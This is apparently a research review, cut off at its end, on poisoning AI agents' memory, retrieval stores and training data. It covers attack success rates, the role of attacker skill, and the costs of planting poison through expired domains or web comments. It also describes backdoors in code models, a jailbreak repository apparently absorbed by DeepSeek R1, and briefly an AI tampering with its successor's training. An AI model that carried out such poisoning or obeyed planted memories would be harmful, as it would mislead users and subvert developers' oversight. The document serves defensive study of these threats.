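| An instruction that waits for a common reply from the user | 68% | 14% | 9% | 76% | 93% | 71% |
| A repeated claim, meant to survive summarising | 45% | 11% | 5% | 85% | 70% | 60% |
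| A false fact | 8% | 6% | 0.5% | 65% | 42% | 27% |
| A false record of a past task | 32% | 12% | 4% | 73% | 35% | 26% |
| A false procedure | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58% | 62% | 36% |

For most attacks on OpenClaw, getting the agent to use a saved instruction was harder than getting it to save one. Direct instructions were the exception, since OpenClaw seldom saved them but used them fairly often once it had. It saved instructions that waited for the user's reply nearly four times as often, but the two attacks had almost the same overall success rate, at 9% for instructions that waited and 8% for direct ones.

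In HERMES, direct instructions and instructions that waited for a reply failed more often at the saving step, while false facts and false records failed more often at the later step.

Both agents ran on the same language model, GPT-OSS-120B, so the differences come from how they handle memory. OpenClaw searches its memory only when the model calls a search tool. HERMES copies its saved memory into the prompt at the start of every session, so a poisoned note doesn't have to outrank other notes in a search. HERMES also has a looser policy on what to save, and it summarises its memory after only 2,200 characters, which gives an attacker more chances to get something into memory.

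MPBench uses only one model, so its exact rates may not hold for others. In some tests, the researchers put the planted text directly into the prompt, labelled as outside data, instead of having the agent fetch it.

### When storing and retrieving are nearly certain

Torres and colleagues tested an attack they call GhostWriter, which arrives in an email or calendar invitation. They used 16 scenarios against five memory systems, each running on four language models, and repeated every test five times. The attacker's aims included misdirecting messages and leaking private information.

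The planted content reached memory in about 98% of tests. With GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the agents then retrieved it in about 94% of tests on average. The activation rate, which is how often the poison changed what the agent did in response to an ordinary request, averaged about 60% across all models.

Activation was therefore the limiting stage. Torres and colleagues say it follows retrieval, but they don't make clear whether the 60% is a share of all tests or only of those in which the agent retrieved the poison. If it is a share of all tests, multiplying it by the earlier rates would count the same failures twice.

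The memory system ExpeL had the lowest activation rates, from 28% to 63% depending on the model. It stores records of how the agent carried out earlier tasks, and Torres and colleagues think the model treats these as examples to consider rather than as facts. MemoryOS with Llama 3.1 8B also had a low rate, 42%, but this was because the agent often failed to carry out the user's request at all, with or without the attacker's change.

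The planted text was easy to retrieve in this test, partly because the memory held notes from only five simulated working days, so few other notes could outrank it. The attacker had also adjusted the text to resemble the kind of request meant to trigger its retrieval. A standard prompt-injection text without this adjustment entered memory about as often, but it changed a later session in at most 17% of tests, partly because the agents seldom retrieved it.

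### Six ordinary memories

A memory that already contains relevant notes can be much harder to poison. In the MINJA attack (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025), an ordinary user can only send queries to an agent whose memory is shared by all users. The attack reportedly poisoned the memory more than 95% of the time and changed answers more than 70% of the time on most datasets. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, January 2026) retested the attack under more realistic conditions.

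The agent answers questions about hospital records. For each question, it retrieves the three most similar past queries and uses them as examples. The attacker wants it to return one patient's data when a clinician asks about another, and the attack succeeds if the agent uses the wrong patient's record.

The attack succeeded 62% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 53% with Llama-3.1-8B when nothing else was in memory. When the researchers put six legitimate queries in memory before the attack, two of them about the patient in question, success fell to about 6% with GPT-4o-mini and 0% with Llama.

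Retrieval now limited the attack on GPT-4o-mini. The poison got into the prompt in about 27% of cases, down from 100%. The agent judged similarity by counting the single-character changes needed to turn one query into another. Poisoned queries contained extra text about the second patient, so ordinary questions about the first patient were closer matches. For the same reason, increasing the number of poisoned queries from two to four had no significant effect.

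With Llama, the last stage appears to have limited the attack's success. The reported injection rate stayed close to 100%, but the model followed the legitimate examples. This is less certain because the researchers sometimes use "injection" to mean poison entering the prompt and sometimes to mean poison entering memory.

When the agent retrieved more memories, the attack worked better:

| Memories retrieved | Success with GPT-4o-mini | Success with Llama-3.1-8B |
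| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 6% | 0% |
| 5 | 20% | 13% |
| 10 | 38% | 27% |

Zou and colleagues found the opposite, that reading more texts reduced the attacker's success. The results differ because of where the poison ranked. In their test, it ranked above the clean texts, so retrieving more texts added only clean ones. In the hospital test, it ranked below the clean memories, so retrieving more memories brought it in. A developer needs to know where poison is likely to rank to tell whether retrieving more results is safer.

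Clean memories probably also help the model when they can't keep the poison out of its prompt. In the last row of the table, memory held six legitimate queries and four poisoned ones, and the agent retrieved all ten. GPT-4o-mini therefore had the poison in its prompt every time, but the attack succeeded only 38% of the time, compared with 62% when memory held only poison.

The test used only one pair of patients and one question. The researchers wrote 50 versions of the attack, but several of their percentages don't correspond to a whole number out of 50. Counting character changes is a crude way to search, and an agent that searches by meaning might rank the poison differently.

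The 21 million passages in the Wikipedia test gave almost no protection, because few of them were close to the target question. In a hospital, the relevant number is how many legitimate queries about the same patient are already in memory, and there may be none for a patient who arrived that morning. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues expect the attack to be very difficult in a real hospital system with millions of records, but that doesn't follow from their results.

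### A longer history, and poison that copies itself

Yang and colleagues tested the effect of existing memories on a larger scale. They gave agents a mixed series of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. The agents started with either an empty memory or memories from about 48 sessions of ordinary conversation (roughly 500 messages).

| Memory system | Later tasks with poison retrieved: empty memory | After conversations | Later tasks on which the agent pursued the attacker's aim: empty memory | After conversations |
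| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A-MEM | 70% | 38% | 8.2% | 4.7% |
| Graphiti | 13% | 5% | 2.7% | 1.5% |
| Letta | 56% | 8% | 14.3% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 38% | 19% | 6.4% | 2.6% |
| Memora | 74% | 44% | 8.4% | 5.3% |

For A-MEM and Memora, the earlier conversations affected retrieval but not how often the agent acted on what it retrieved. It did so in about 12% of retrievals, whether or not the memory had started empty. With the earlier conversations in memory, Letta went from the most vulnerable system to the only one in which the attack never worked. Letta keeps a small block of memory that the agent always sees, and Yang and colleagues suggest that those conversations influenced what went into it.

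These conversations had little to do with the later tasks, whereas the hospital queries concerned the same patient, so the conversations were less likely to be retrieved instead of the poisoned entries. Even with the conversations in memory, an agent using Memora pursued the attacker's aim on at least one later task in 45% of runs.

A single planted passage can also end up in several places without further work by the attacker. An agent that retrieves poison and acts on it may save a record of what it did, and that record also contains the poison. With A-MEM, about 40% of the sessions that retrieved poison included a copy that a later session had written or altered. After the researchers improved the planted text, the figure rose to 63%. Yang and colleagues suggest that several matching notes may make the instruction look like an established rule, so the agent would be more likely to follow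 it.

### Poison in several pieces

Using more records can also make an attack less likely to succeed, if the attack needs all of them at once. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks that split a harmful claim among several notes, each of which looks harmless. The agent is misled only if it retrieves all the notes and combines them. If an attack needed three notes, and the agent had an independent 80% chance of retrieving each, it would retrieve all three only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 51%).

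In tests with filters that check each note before the agent saves it, the main obstacle for these divided attacks was getting every note retrieved. In 39% of cases, the notes got past the filter but the agent didn't retrieve them all. When it did, they changed its answer 84% of the time.

Without any defence, attacks divided into pieces changed the agent's answer in 52% of cases, averaged over ten models, even though the agent had to retrieve every piece. A single openly harmful note did so in 45%. The most successful attacks used a single note that had no effect until a particular kind of task came up. They worked in 77% of cases, perhaps because the agent had to retrieve only one note and that note looked relevant to the task.

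## How much does skill add when the amount of poison is fixed?

Two attackers who each plant one document can get very different results. In one experiment, an assistant saved a false memory 3% of the time when the document contained a simple attack and 99% of the time when it contained a refined one. The refined attack still depended on the user later asking about something related to the memory.

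Skill includes knowing the target, writing effective poison and improving it through feedback. Experiments rarely measure these separately. An attacker who tests drafts on a copy of the target learns about the target while improving the writing, so comparing the first draft with the last measures the combined effect of all three.

### One document, two attacks

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) studies an attack called sleeper memory poisoning. The attacker controls a document that a user gives to an assistant, such as a web page or a legal filing, and tries to make the assistant save a false memory about the user. The memory has no effect until a later conversation makes it relevant. The attacker can't see the model's parameters, standing instructions or existing memories.

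The researchers compared two attacks, each using one document per attempt. The simple attack put the false memory in a made-up user review. For the refined attack, one language model wrote candidate texts, a second explained why they had failed, and the first tried again. This produced a template that could carry any false memory in any document. The table shows how often each assistant saved a false memory about the user's preferences, beliefs or similar matters when it decided for itself what to save.

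| Model | Simple attack | Refined attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.0% | 99.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.2% | 99.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 64.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.4% | 88.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 62.8% | 95.0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 79.0% | 96.2% |

Skill accounted for nearly all of the attacks' success on the two GPT models, but on DeepSeek the simple attack worked about four times in five. The simple attack was adapted from research on agents that fetch web pages, so a moderately careful attacker might beat its 3% success rate on GPT-5.4.

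The design of the memory also affected how much skill the attacker needed. When a separate program decided what to remember, the simple attack on DeepSeek fell from 79.0% to 5.4%, while the refined attack fell only to 86.4%. Skill wasn't always enough, since the refined attack reached 97.0% on GPT-5.4 but only 6.5% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when the false memories were meant to change how an agent uses its tools.

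Pulipaka and colleagues also tried the refined attack on the public ChatGPT and Claude websites, where it worked in 24 of 25 cases on each. They chose these cases from attacks that had already succeeded in their experiments, so the results show that the attack also works on real products, but not how often a new one would work.

### What better writing left unsolved

A saved false memory affects a later conversation only if the system retrieves it. The researchers put false memories among ordinary ones and started new conversations. For memories about the user, the system retrieved the false memory in 90% to 95% of conversations on a related subject, but in only 3% to 8% of those on an unrelated one. For memories about tool use, the rates were 94% to 98% and 13% to 18%. An attacker can word a memory to match likely questions, but cannot control what the user asks.

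For the attack to work, the assistant must then act on what it retrieves. GPT-5.4 saved nearly every false memory about the user but was the least likely of the six models to use one. In related conversations where the model had retrieved the false memory, GPT-5.4 used it 42% of the time, compared with 85% for DeepSeek.

Multiplying the success rates of the three stages gives an estimate of how much skill helped overall. On related questions, the refined attack would change GPT-5.4's behaviour about 39% of the time (99.4% × 94% × 42%), compared with about 1% for the simple attack. On DeepSeek, the refined attack would succeed 78% of the time and the simple attack 64%. These estimates assume that the assistants would retrieve and use memories from either attack equally often. On unrelated questions, even the refined attack succeeded at most 1% of the time.

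Once an assistant saves 99% of false memories, an attacker can improve the attack only at a later stage, which may need a different skill. Agents also readily saved the standard injection text that Torres and colleagues tested but seldom retrieved it, so that attack was limited at a later stage too.

### Retrieved but unconvincing

In *MemMorph* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), every memory attack added three records to a store of 300. The attacker wanted the agent to pick a risky tool, such as one that shuts down a server, when the right choice was a safe one, such as one that inspects the logs. ASR here is the share of tasks on which the agent picked the risky tool.

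The table compares MemMorph, the researchers' own attack, with PoisonedRAG, which Zou and colleagues designed for document stores. "Retrieved" means that at least one poisoned record reached the agent. The ASRs are averages over ten models.

| Benchmark | PoisonedRAG: retrieved | PoisonedRAG: ASR | MemMorph: retrieved | MemMorph: ASR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MetaTool | 81.7% | 62.0% | 93.8% | 78.1% |
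| τ²-Bench | 78.4% | 40.7% | 90.5% | 59.2% |
| ToolBench | 79.8% | 44.1% | 92.6% | 74.8% |

Across the three benchmarks, agents retrieved PoisonedRAG's records on 80% of tasks and the attack succeeded on 49%, while MemMorph's records were retrieved on 92% and its attack succeeded on 71%. If PoisonedRAG's records had been retrieved as often as MemMorph's, and had worked at the same rate once retrieved, its success rate would have been about 56%. Retrieval explains roughly a third of the gap, and the rest probably comes from how persuasive the records were. MemMorph also beat the strongest rival attack on each benchmark, by average margins of 14.7 to 25.9 points, though its lead was probably wider because those rivals were built for other purposes.

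The combination of records also mattered. When all three records offered the same kind of evidence, ASR on MetaTool fell from 78.6% to 59.4%. Agents also retrieved them less often, so weaker persuasion explains only part of the drop.

Skill mattered more when the attacker had poorer access. When the attacker had to get the records saved through conversation, where the memory system could rewrite them, the full attack fell from 78.6% to 71.4% on MetaTool. A version without one of the careful editing steps fell much further, from 52.8% to 16.8%.

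Ordinary records still crowded out the poison even when it was well written. When Zhang and colleagues increased the number of ordinary records in the store from 300 to 2,000, MemMorph's success rate dropped to 43.1%.

How the poison is written also matters in training data. With the same number of poisoned documents, Hu and colleagues' attack worked far better when the documents stated rules in prose than when they gave demonstrations.

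### Choosing which examples to poison

An attacker can choose carefully which training examples to poison. *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (Lee, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this helps when the trigger and the number of poisoned examples are fixed. It compared picking examples at random with training a model to estimate which examples will best teach the link between the trigger and the payload. The targets were small models that check or repair code, which are much simpler than agents.

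In the repair task, the attack succeeded if the model responded to the trigger by writing the attacker's faulty code exactly. The attacker poisoned either 93 (0.20%) or 116 (0.25%) of the 46,680 training examples.

| Type of trigger | 93 examples, random | 93 examples, carefully chosen | 116 examples, random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Condition that is never true | 57.8% | 84.8% | 97.9% |
| Varied code that does nothing | 48.3% | 61.3% | 80.4% |
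| Check that always passes | 73.4% | 78.1% | 95.9% |
| Renamed function | 50.7% | 87.7% | 93.2% |
| Number written in another form | 56.3% | 73.0% | 84.6% |

When the attacker had 93 poisoned examples, choosing them carefully instead of at random raised the attack success rate by 5 to 37 percentage points. But for every trigger, adding 23 random examples, about a quarter more poison, raised it by more than careful choice did. With 116 examples, careful choice added at most about 5 points. Skill helped most where success was rising steeply with the amount of poison.

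When examples were chosen at random, results varied widely between runs. With 93 examples, the standard deviations were 24 to 36 points, so an attacker choosing at random might succeed almost completely or mostly fail. Careful choice made the results much more consistent for three of the five triggers.

Adding more poison didn't always make up for choosing the examples at random. In another task, the model judged whether two pieces of code did the same thing. With the trigger that rewrote a number, 136 carefully chosen examples gave an ASR of 86.9%, compared with 79.3% for 160 random ones.

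### What knowledge of the target is worth

In most of these tests, the careful attacker had the same model design, training settings and data as the victim. Lee and colleagues then removed these advantages one at a time. Using a different model design to choose the examples lowered ASR by at most 3.0 points.

That loss is small, but it can be a large share of the modest gain from careful choice. The losses were largest in a test where the victim looked for defects in code and the attacker poisoned 0.3% of its training data. Careful choice had added 4.0 points with one trigger and 7.4 with another. Assuming the wrong model design reduced those gains by 2.3 and 3.0 points, or about 60% and 40%. All these differences are small compared with the variation between runs, so the true loss from not knowing the design could be anywhere from close to zero to the whole gain.

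In the same test, an attacker with only a quarter of the victim's training data did slightly better with one trigger and about 10 points better with the other, which the researchers can't explain. They removed only one kind of knowledge at a time, so an attacker who lacked every kind might do worse.

Knowledge of the target also mattered fairly little for MemMorph. Zhang and colleagues assumed that the attacker had a copy of the memory system, which is realistic for open-source agents. When they used the same records against two other memory systems, average success fell by 8 to 12 points, but the attack still worked on more than half the tasks.

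Knowing about a particular defence can help an attacker much more. When the assistant had standing instructions designed to resist false memories, the refined attack from Pulipaka and colleagues got Kimi to save one only 6.2% of the time. An attacker who knew the format of the defended prompt and repeated the refinement raised this to 64.6%. On Claude and Gemini, the rate stayed at 0% even with this knowledge. Against a simpler version of the defence, the informed attack did worse on three of the six models.

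Some tests give the attacker both more knowledge and more access. *Membrane* (2026) describes a memory of safe and unsafe requests that helps an agent decide what to refuse. When an attacker knew nothing about the system's internal workings, it retrieved the poisoned entries 2.3% to 7.5% of the time. A second attacker, who knew the exact format and could write entries directly, still had little success, with poison appearing in 3.5% to 9.2% of the sets of entries retrieved.

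### When feedback helps

Feedback is most useful when it shows where an attack failed. In *When Experience Becomes a Backdoor*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) attacked agents that practise on a set of tasks and use the experience to write themselves reusable instructions. The attacker could add only a fixed number of practice tasks, which a language model revised over several rounds. The model received the agent's records, but it revised the tasks mainly according to whether the whole attack had worked.

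This attack succeeded on an average of 28.8% of triggered tasks across eight combinations of agent and benchmark, and never succeeded in three of them. An attack could fail because the malicious rule never entered the agent's instructions, because the agent didn't load those instructions, or because it loaded them and ignored the rule. Fixing one problem could cause another. One revision raised how often the rule entered the instructions from 40% to 80%, but the agent then never loaded them. In another case, the success rate fell from 53% to zero in one round and never recovered. Lin and colleagues got better results by tracking each stage separately, undoing harmful revisions and keeping a record of what had failed.

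Feedback can also improve an attack against one target without helping much against others. The improved texts that Yang and colleagues used against the memory system Letta worked on 46% of later tasks when the agent ran on GPT-5.6-Luna, but on only 15% when it ran on GLM-5.3-Flash. The GLM agent retrieved the poison on every task and the GPT agent on only 72% of them, so the difference came from how the models responded to the poison.

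An attacker who poisons web text can practise only on a substitute model, and must then hope that the result carries over.

### Evidence from jailbreaks and prompt injection

Two larger studies measure how attack success changes with the attacker's ability or number of attempts. One covers jailbreaks (prompts that make a model comply with requests it was trained to refuse), and the other mainly covers prompt injection. Their results suggest how the success of poisoning might change with the same factors, but neither study measures this.

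*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 600 pairs of language models, with one model attacking the other. For each pair, it took the best result from four attack methods, with up to 25 attempts per harmful request. It measured both models' ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning.

If the attacker answers a share *a* of the questions correctly and the target a share *t*, the capability gap is

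gap = ln(*a* / (1 − *a*)) − ln(*t* / (1 − *t*))

The logarithms stretch the two ends of the scale, so going from 90% to 95% counts for more than going from 50% to 55%. The median curve across targets was

ASR = 1 / (1 + *e*^(0.79 − 1.73 × gap))

Against a target that scores 60%, this gives a success rate of 10% for an attacker that scores 40%, 31% for one that also scores 60%, 71% for one that scores 80% and 91% for one that scores 90%. On the median curve, success declines over a wide range of ability, although the paper describes a sharp drop once the target is more capable than the attacker.

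Panfilov and colleagues used this curve to predict how often human attackers will succeed against future models. They assumed that a person would score 89.8% on the test, and predicted that this person would succeed 31% of the time against an equally capable model and about 11% of the time against one that scored 95%. This prediction is shaky, because people learn new tricks and share them, and a multiple-choice test measures skill at attacking only indirectly. Four early Llama models also resisted attacks much better than their scores predicted, probably because of their safety training.

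Attacker skill may well matter for poisoning too, especially where a planted note has to persuade an agent. The target's capability is less likely to protect it against backdoors from training. More capable models were harder to jailbreak, but Bowen and colleagues found that larger models usually learned more from poisoned training data.

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study of repeated attempts, tested whether an attacker gains from learning or simply from trying more often. One version of the attacker made independent attempts, while the other saw the result of each attempt before making the next. An attack counted as successful if any attempt worked. Both versions succeeded more often with more attempts, but the one that could learn had a higher success rate, and its lead generally widened as attempts increased.

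### Can AI models supply the skill?

Language models already do much of the writing and revising in these attacks. They refined the texts used by Pulipaka and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues, and drafted the first versions of MemMorph's records. Attackers don't always need an advanced model. Zhang and colleagues practised on an agent running Llama-3-8B, a small open model from 2024, and the resulting records succeeded on up to 85.9% of tasks against Claude Opus 4.1.

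AI models can also match or outperform people at prompt injection. Wallace and colleagues reused scenarios from a public competition in which people had attacked AI agents. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human attackers when it had one attempt and couldn't query the target, and better than them when it could query the target. The researchers then trained GPT-Red, a specialised attacker that started as GPT-5.5, by having it compete against models that were learning to resist it. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), a summary of the work, reports that GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people.

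The researchers caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss. GPT-Red could also query the target repeatedly and sometimes see a full record of what it had done, which a poisoner may be unable to do. However, an attacker may be able to get similar feedback from a simulation. GPT-Red practised on a simulated version of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, then got the real agent to cut a price, order a new item and offer it at a loss, and cancel another customer's order.

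A strong attacking model can also help defenders. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red for internal use and trained GPT-5.6 on its attacks. After this training, GPT-Red's success rate against GPT-5.6 was below 4% in the competition scenarios. An attacker using a publicly available model may therefore face a target trained against a better attacker.

Safety training is another obstacle, since many models refuse to help write attacks. It is a weak obstacle for open models because users can retrain them. Panfilov and colleagues removed the refusals from 22 models this way while keeping the models' general abilities.

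For memory attacks, AI can now supply most of the writing skill if the attacker can practise on a similar agent. Someone still has to choose the goal, build the practice environment and define success, and researchers did this in all these studies. None of the studies compared beginners working with and without AI, so it is unknown how much of this work a beginner could also hand over to AI. There is less evidence that AI helps with poisoning training data, because testing each draft requires training a model.

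## What does it cost to place the poison, and which attackers can afford it?

In most of the experiments on training data, researchers put the poison directly into the dataset. An outside attacker has to get it through web crawlers and filters, and also pays for the poison that never reaches the dataset. The cost depends on the route and on how much poison the model must be trained on.

### The price of expired domains

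*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) gives the best-known price. It examines ten image datasets that are distributed as lists of web addresses and captions. Users download the images themselves, sometimes years after the list came out. By then some of the domains have expired, and whoever buys one can put a different image at the old address. For $60 a year or less, an attacker could control at least 0.01% of each dataset. In LAION-400M, which lists about 408 million images, that is roughly 41,000 images at about a seventh of a cent each.

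Far fewer images were enough to cause harm. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M (0.00025% of the dataset) and trained a model on the result. The model mislabeled a chosen image 60% of the time. With another 1,000 images, the attack made a safety filter treat a chosen image as obscene more than 90% of the time.

These prices are now mostly of historical interest. Six of the ten datasets have since adopted integrity checks, which can reveal a swapped image. The method also works only if users download the material after the attacker buys the domain. Much of the text for language models comes from Common Crawl, a public archive that keeps its own copy of each page, so buying a domain later doesn't change the copies already made. The poison has to be online when the crawler visits. Carlini and colleagues found that this timing is feasible even on Wikipedia,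 where editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, because Wikipedia makes its public snapshots on a predictable schedule.

### Comments on other people's pages

An attacker can also post comments on other people's web pages. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how many such comments would end up in training data. To avoid harming real sites, they replaced existing comments in archived pages with their own text, then ran the pages through the tools used to build Dolma 3, an openly documented training dataset.

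1. Of about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, 3.4% had comments.
2. When the tools converted those pages to plain text, 71.9% of the planted comments survived.
3. Of the pages with surviving comments, 5.5% passed the filters. The filters for form, language and quality let through 28.8%, 40.4% and 47.1% in turn.

These rates multiply to 0.13%. An attacker picking pages at random would have to try to poison about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the dataset, the number that sufficed for the gibberish backdoor. Graf and colleagues allow for lower survival and estimate 100,000 to 1 million pages.

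The figure of 190,000 includes pages with no comments. An attacker who skipped those would need only about 6,300 comments, since roughly 4% of comments on suitable pages reach the dataset. But only about 23% of the pages with comment systems let visitors post without an account. The simulation also didn't test moderation or spam filters, because it replaced comments that sites had already published. Account requirements and filtering would both raise the number of attempts needed, perhaps by a lot.

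The number of documents an attacker needs also depends on the kind of poison. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text in a cleaner style before training on it. When Graf and colleagues tried this, claims that one brand was better than another survived in 65.3% of documents, but gibberish survived in only 1.2%. If a developer rewrites everything, the gibberish attack would need about 80 times as many documents as it would without rewriting.

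Having GPT-4.1 revise the comments over several rounds with feedback from the filters did not significantly improve their survival. Buying advertisements would not help either, because they load only when a browser runs the page's code, which Common Crawl's crawler doesn't do. Graf and colleagues found over a million advertising slots in the archived pages but no text advertisements.

### What the comments do to a model

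Graf and colleagues then pretrained models on web text containing comments that favoured one of two rival companies, such as Boeing over Airbus, and afterwards fine-tuned them on clean conversations. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a statement favouring the attacker's choice than to the same statement with the names swapped. The table shows the percentage-point increase over an unpoisoned model of the same size, before and after fine-tuning.

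| Parameters | 0.001% poison: before | After | 0.01% poison: before | After | 0.1% poison: before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 65 million | 3.0 | 1.8 | 9.5 | 5.5 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 3.1 | 16.0 | 5.3 | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 4.2 | 15.1 | 2.9 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 1.5 | 17.6 | 2.7 | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 2.3 | 18.7 | 3.3 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

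All the pretrained models shifted towards the attacker's choice, but larger models kept less of the shift after fine-tuning. At the highest dose, the smallest model kept about 40% of it and the largest about 14%. In the largest model, a hundred times as much poison increased the shift that remained after fine-tuning only from 2.3 to 2.6 points. With only 20 test questions for each pair of companies, differences of two or three points may be noise.

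Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend. Their agent backdoor grew stronger with model size and survived clean post-training. The difference may arise because a general preference has no trigger, so ordinary conversations can overwrite it. Hu and colleagues' largest model was also three times as big. Given these results, poisoning pretraining data seems a poor use of resources for an attacker who only wants to promote a company.

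The table also offers evidence on whether the count or the rate of poisoned tokens matters. Graf and colleagues trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so at the same rate, a larger model saw more poison. The 65-million-parameter model at 0.01% and the 709-million-parameter model at 0.001% saw nearly the same amount, about 260,000 and 284,000 poisoned tokens. Before fine-tuning, they shifted by 9.5 and 11.1 points despite the tenfold difference in rate, which favours the count. Another pair fits less well. About 600,000 poisoned tokens shifted the 150-million-parameter model by 16.0 points, while 520,000 shifted the largest model by only 11.2, at a tenth of the rate. Model size varies within both pairs, so neither comparison isolates the effect of count or rate.

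### The same dose in a full-size dataset

The cost of backdooring an agent depends on this question. The successful agent backdoor used about 500,000 documents, or 0.1% of 100 billion tokens. Suppose a developer trains on 15 trillion tokens, 150 times as much text. The costs below assume an illustrative price of one cent or ten cents for each document that reaches the dataset.

| | If the count matters | If the rate matters |
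| --- | --- | --- |
| Poisoned tokens needed | 100 million | 15 billion |
| Documents of 200 tokens | 500,000 | 75 million |
| Share of the dataset | 0.00067% | 0.1% |
| Cost at 1 cent per document | $5,000 | $750,000 |
| Cost at 10 cents per document | $50,000 | $7.5 million |

At the lower price, one person with savings could afford the first cost, but the second would require an organisation. Both estimates could be too high, because far fewer documents might have been enough.

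Comments alone might supply the first amount but not the second. Each monthly release of Common Crawl has roughly 2 billion pages, according to DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit of propaganda in the archive. About 68 million of those pages have comments. If an attacker commented on all of them, and 0.13% of the release's pages ended up in the dataset with a planted comment of about 50 tokens, the planted text would total 130 million tokens. That is slightly more than the first amount and less than 1% of the second. Developers combine many releases, so an attacker could spread the work over years, but the amount of clean text would grow as well.

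The existing evidence favours the view that success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the dataset, which supports the lower cost estimate. However, the strongest evidence, from Souly and colleagues' pretraining runs, used gibberish as the payload and stopped at 260 billion tokens. The attack considered here assumes a dataset almost 60 times larger and a command as the payload. The lower estimate is therefore a cautious assumption for a developer, but an attacker who relies on it risks placing too little poison.

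Practice can cost as much as placement. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, pretraining Hu and colleagues' largest model once would cost about $5,000.

### Which attackers can reach which data

RAND's five levels of operational capacity give a rough idea of which attackers have that much money, though applying them to poisoning takes some guesswork. RAND (2024) designed them to judge who could steal a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and left training-data poisoning out of its analysis. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the same levels for the theft of research ideas.

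In the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) report *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) expect outsiders to be limited mostly to poisoning pretraining data, since most post-training data is private and reaching it usually takes an insider. One exception is user ratings of a model's answers, which an attacker could manipulate from an ordinary account.

The people, time and budgets in the next table come from RAND. The entry points come from both Banerjee and Aarne's account and the experiments described so far.

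| Level | People and time | Budget | Entry points within plausible reach | Basis for the match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OC1: amateurs | One person with some expertise, several days | $1,000 | Web pages, comments and public code; pages and emails that agents read | Attempts observed through public code and web links; otherwise judgement |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | The same in larger amounts; a published model or dataset; practice on a copy of an agent | Judgement, apart from the measured price of expired domains |
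| OC3: criminal groups | Ten professionals, several months | $1 million | Hundreds of thousands of web documents; a hacked supplier or tool | Judgement |
| OC3: insiders | An employee with far fewer resources | Not specified | Post-training data and private document stores | Judgement |
| OC4: leading state groups | 100 people, a year | $10 million | Millions of web documents; recruited insiders | Judgement |
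| OC5: top-priority state operations | 1,000 people, several years | $1 billion | Every entry point, including closely guarded training systems | Judgement |

RAND assumes that attackers at each level of its scale can do everything those at lower levels can. This is only roughly true for poisoning, where access can matter more than money. RAND puts insiders and criminal groups on the same level because defending against either takes a similar investment, even though their strengths are very different.

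Banerjee and Aarne think states are the most likely to attack a leading model because they have strong motives, large budgets and a record of sabotaging industrial systems, though fear of retaliation holds them back somewhat. They rate insiders as moderately likely attackers and single out executives, who can often override security controls. They think terrorist groups are about as likely to attack as insiders but less likely to succeed, since these groups would mostly be limited to crude poisoning of public data. They also consider an AI system that tampers with the training of its successor, which they regard as a future risk.

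The list leaves out criminals who want money, on the grounds that ransomware and data theft pay better for less effort. This is reasonable for backdoors in a leading model, which take months to appear and may never work, but less convincing for an agent's memory or document store. An attacker can plant a false note about a supplier's bank details by sending an email, and one successful note could redirect a payment.

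### The repository and DeepSeek

*Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025) describes a real case that involved one person. Pliny, who uses a pseudonym, kept a public code repository of jailbreaks for more than 25 models. In January 2025, users found that a short request mentioning Pliny made R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, drop its restrictions even without web access. Figueroa and Pliny concluded that DeepSeek had trained on the repository. In July 2024, an acquaintance of Figueroa's had predicted that planted text would take about six months to show up in new models.

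The attack took very few resources and, if the account is right, produced a working jailbreak in a major model. But that conclusion is based only on the model's behaviour, without an inspection of its training data. Weak safeguards could also explain why R1 complied. Replacing Pliny's name with an invented one would have helped test this, but the account reports no such test. Banerjee and Aarne call the case a successful backdoor, but the evidence is too weak to support that claim.

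Pliny made a similar claim about Qwen 2.5-Max, an Alibaba model, but there the text worked through the model's search tool. The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics* reports that Pliny had put the text online months earlier and that an 11-word request was enough to use it. The same public page can therefore poison training data, search results or both, so it is hard to tell from a model's answers alone which route worked.

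### The Pravda network

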